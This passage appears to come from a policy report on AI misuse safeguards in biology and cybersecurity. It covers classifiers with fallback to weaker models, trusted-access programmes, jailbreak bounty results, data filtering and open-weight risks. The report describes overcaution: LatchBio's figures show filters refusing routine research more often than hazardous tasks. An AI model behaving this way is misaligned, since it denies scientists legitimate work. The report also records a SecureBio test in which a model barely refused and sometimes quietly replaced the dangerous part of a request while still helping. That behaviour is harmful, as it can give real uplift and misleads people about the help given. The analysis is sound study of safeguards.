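| Reasoning over provided material | Checks on requests and answers | Experiments on what gets blocked, not on uplift |
| Tool use | Limits on search | Experiments with harmless questions, argument for hazardous ones |
| Tool use | Limits on software and outside services | Argument |

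The rows overlap, since a check on answers can also catch a hazardous fact that the model recalled. The evidence on search comes from *BrowseComp-Plus*, where a worse search engine cut two models' scores by more than half, but the questions were harmless and no people took part. The argument for limiting outside services is that a company selling laboratory materials can check the customer and the order, whichever model the customer used.

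### Classifiers and fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen for misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

Anthropic at first set its biology classifier to block almost all biology questions, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. People can now get help with symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker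 model, now Opus 5, because harmless and harmful work in those fields can look the same. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

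harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

About 99% of the flags would be false alarms. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the appeal of fallback over refusal, because the 9,999 innocent users still get an answer, though a weaker one.

The published tests of how well the classifiers resist attack mainly concern cybersecurity. In a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks, though nobody was trying to get round the safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible.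 It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can spot them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps 30 days of traffic partly for this purpose. These results are weaker evidence about the biology classifier, which has to draw a different line between allowed and blocked requests.

Fallback also protects only to the extent that the second model is less capable or has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company's most capable model scored 85.1% on a protein design test, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. The gap was wider on one cybersecurity test, at 76.3% against 67.6%. If Opus 5.5 were the fallback, moving a protein design request to it would withhold very little ability, and most of the protection would have to come from the classifiers on Opus.

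### Trusted access

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for approved users. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to train a second model for specialists, but the version everyone uses still contains all the knowledge that the classifiers restrict access to.

To be approved for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation proves its identity, describes its security work and attests that it has certain security controls. Anthropic then assigns it to the Defense, Red Team or Specialized Access tier. Individuals can join only the Defense tier. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access, and whether the work is mainly for military, intelligence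 or police customers.

Anthropic monitors how approved organisations use the model and can narrow or withdraw their access. Approved firms may apply to do security work for clients, but those clients may receive only finished products, such as a report or repaired code, and may not prompt the model or see its raw output. These rules address a weakness of vetting, which can establish who an applicant is but not what a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account will do later.

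For biology, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Participants get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay on.

OpenAI uses a similar combination. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security.

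### One model under several safeguard settings

When a company switches off its classifiers for trusted users, the next safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. SecureBio measured how well that training worked in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, by giving several versions the same set of hazardous biology tasks. All the versions shared the same underlying model.

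| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Tasks refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full public safeguards, three versions | 100% |

The first version without classifiers refused almost nothing, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. Testing only the public versions would have missed this, because the classifiers blocked every request before the model could comply or refuse. The model clearly had the ability, since the version without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the tasks.

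Sometimes the first version replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. That reduces the immediate risk, but SecureBio points out that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous original. A count of refusals would not distinguish this response from full cooperation.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The quick repair is a good argument for letting outsiders test each layer separately. However, SecureBio confirmed the repair with the same tasks that had exposed the problem, so the 100% score doesn't show how the updated model responds to other hazardous requests. It also doesn't show whether the model can still distinguish hazardous requests from harmless ones, since a model that refused all biology requests would get the same score.

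### Separate knowledge for registered users

Fable and Mythos contain the same knowledge, so a successful jailbreak of Fable could expose the knowledge in Mythos. Kyle O'Brien described a design that avoids this in a reply to Jerry Wei about data filtering. A developer would train one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. The general version would go straight to the usual final training. The other would first be trained on the documents that the filter had removed, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

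O'Brien suggests that the general version, perhaps with knowledge up to the first year of a doctorate, could serve more than 99% of users. The design assumes that few people need the sensitive knowledge and that misuse comes mainly from the general public. Anthropic also worries about well-resourced attackers, who may be better able to get through registration or steal the fuller model.

It isn't clear whether knowledge added late would be as useful to a scientist as knowledge the model had throughout training. The removable parameters tested in *Beyond Data Filtering* might avoid that problem, because a developer could train one model, keep the sensitive parameters for registered users and delete them for everyone else. So far the researchers have tried this only on very small models.

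A restricted database would keep the sensitive knowledge outside the model. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but when a registered user asked a question, the system could also retrieve documents from a closed collection. The operator could log each document the system retrieved, remove a document at any time, and cut off a user without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book results support this idea, but only for facts a document states outright.

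In the invented dishwasher trial, the public's success rate drops from 40% to 15% with the stripped model and no manual. Registered users, who get the stripped model and the manual, succeed 52% of the time, compared with 60% if they had the original model. But the design protects only documents that people can't easily get elsewhere, because if the manual is on a public website, anyone can paste it into the stripped model and reach 52% too.

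This is one reason for proposals to control biological data at its source. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, proposes a scale of Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open, with tighter controls on the small share that could teach a model about dangerous traits of pathogens, such as what makes a virus spread more easily. This would work better for new data than old, because nobody can recall copies of a dataset that has been public for years. It would also affect every model trained later, including open-weight ones, whereas a company's classifiers protect only that company's models. The case for it rests on argument, as the table indicates, and depends on whether officials can identify the risky data before researchers publish it.

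### When does a document make a model dangerous?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if it answers from a source that people could find and use themselves. Anthropic's definition of uplift for Fable 5 is compatible with this, since it counts help that attackers could not have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. But people may be able to find a document without being able to use it.

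If the document states the answer plainly, most people will succeed without the model, so the model can add little. If the document is a table of raw measurements that takes years of training to interpret, a novice will probably fail alone, and a model that can interpret the table could add a great deal.

Anthropic offers some evidence that models can do this kind of interpretation. It gave its models unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, and asked them to predict how genetic changes to a virus used to deliver treatments would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

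The results were unpublished, so the models could not have recalled them, although related papers may have helped. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait of this type to predict. Anthropic compared the models with other software, so the test did not measure how much the models would help a person.

The trials with novices had mixed results. Models gave no overall benefit once everyone had the key virology paper, but they helped a great deal on the software task with supplied data. In Active Site's laboratory, models often misread the data. When novices are given a document, a model can therefore be redundant, very useful or misleading, depending on what the document leaves them to work out and whether the model gets it right.

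If a document states a dangerous fact outright, stopping the model from reading it achieves little while people can still read it themselves, so the document itself needs protecting. If the danger lies in interpreting the document, a classifier has to examine both what the user uploads and what the model concludes from it, because the user's question may be as innocuous as "What do these results mean?"

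### What open-weight release takes away

Classifiers, fallback and monitoring work because users reach the model through the developer's computers. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out all of these, and the developer can't vet them or withdraw their access. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but users can undo that training. SecureBio's first version without classifiers refused only about one request in fifty before anyone had tried to weaken it, which suggests that little might then prevent misuse.

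Two kinds of protection still work after a model's weights are published. Data filtering limits recall, at least until someone trains the model on the missing material. Controls outside the model, such as restrictions on sensitive datasets and checks by laboratory suppliers, also apply to people who use open-weight models. A developer could therefore publish a filtered model and keep a less filtered one on its own servers for registered users. The filtering would work for longer if the removed documents were hard to get.

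A competitor can also use distillation to copy a restricted model's abilities from its answers, then release the copy without safeguards. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to look for distillation as well as for weapons and hacking. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, restricting a hosted one takes little away from attackers but still burdens its honest users, as Reflection AI's choice of baseline for Beam implied.

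### The cost to legitimate research

Biologists bear much of that burden. When Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists in August 2026, it said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus models. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations at launch, which left out most of the world's vaccine researchers, though Anthropic planned to expand access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

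Scientists in other fields seem to lose little. On a general test of scientific computing, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The 0.7-point difference could easily be noise, and an average over many subjects would hide a large loss in one of them.

The best evidence on biology comes from LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on these tasks. They refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

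LatchBio concludes that the safeguards react more to the wording of a request than to the biology. The routine tasks support this, because they were full of words that a filter might look for. But the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs, so the test was bound to be hard for filters that look for them. The results show that concealed hazards often get through, but they don't show that the safeguards would miss an attacker who asked openly. LatchBio also cites the 0.91 correlation between the two refusal rates, but this is weaker evidence, because the correlation would also appear if some companies were simply more cautious than others.

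Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%. LatchBio suggests that letting models reason about the risk could improve their judgement, and tested this by asking them to judge each task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok, xAI's model, caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. But in one set-up GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%. On these figures, reasoning made the model more likely to flag both routine and hazardous tasks, but not clearly better at telling them apart. LatchBio calls the result preliminary because the filters left few tasks for the models to judge.

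Security work has similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says interventions were one reason its users wanted to depend less on Claude. Anthropic has since let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, but not build attacks on them, and expects about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for users of its coding tool. If blocked users move to an open-weight model, the developer also loses the chance to monitor them.
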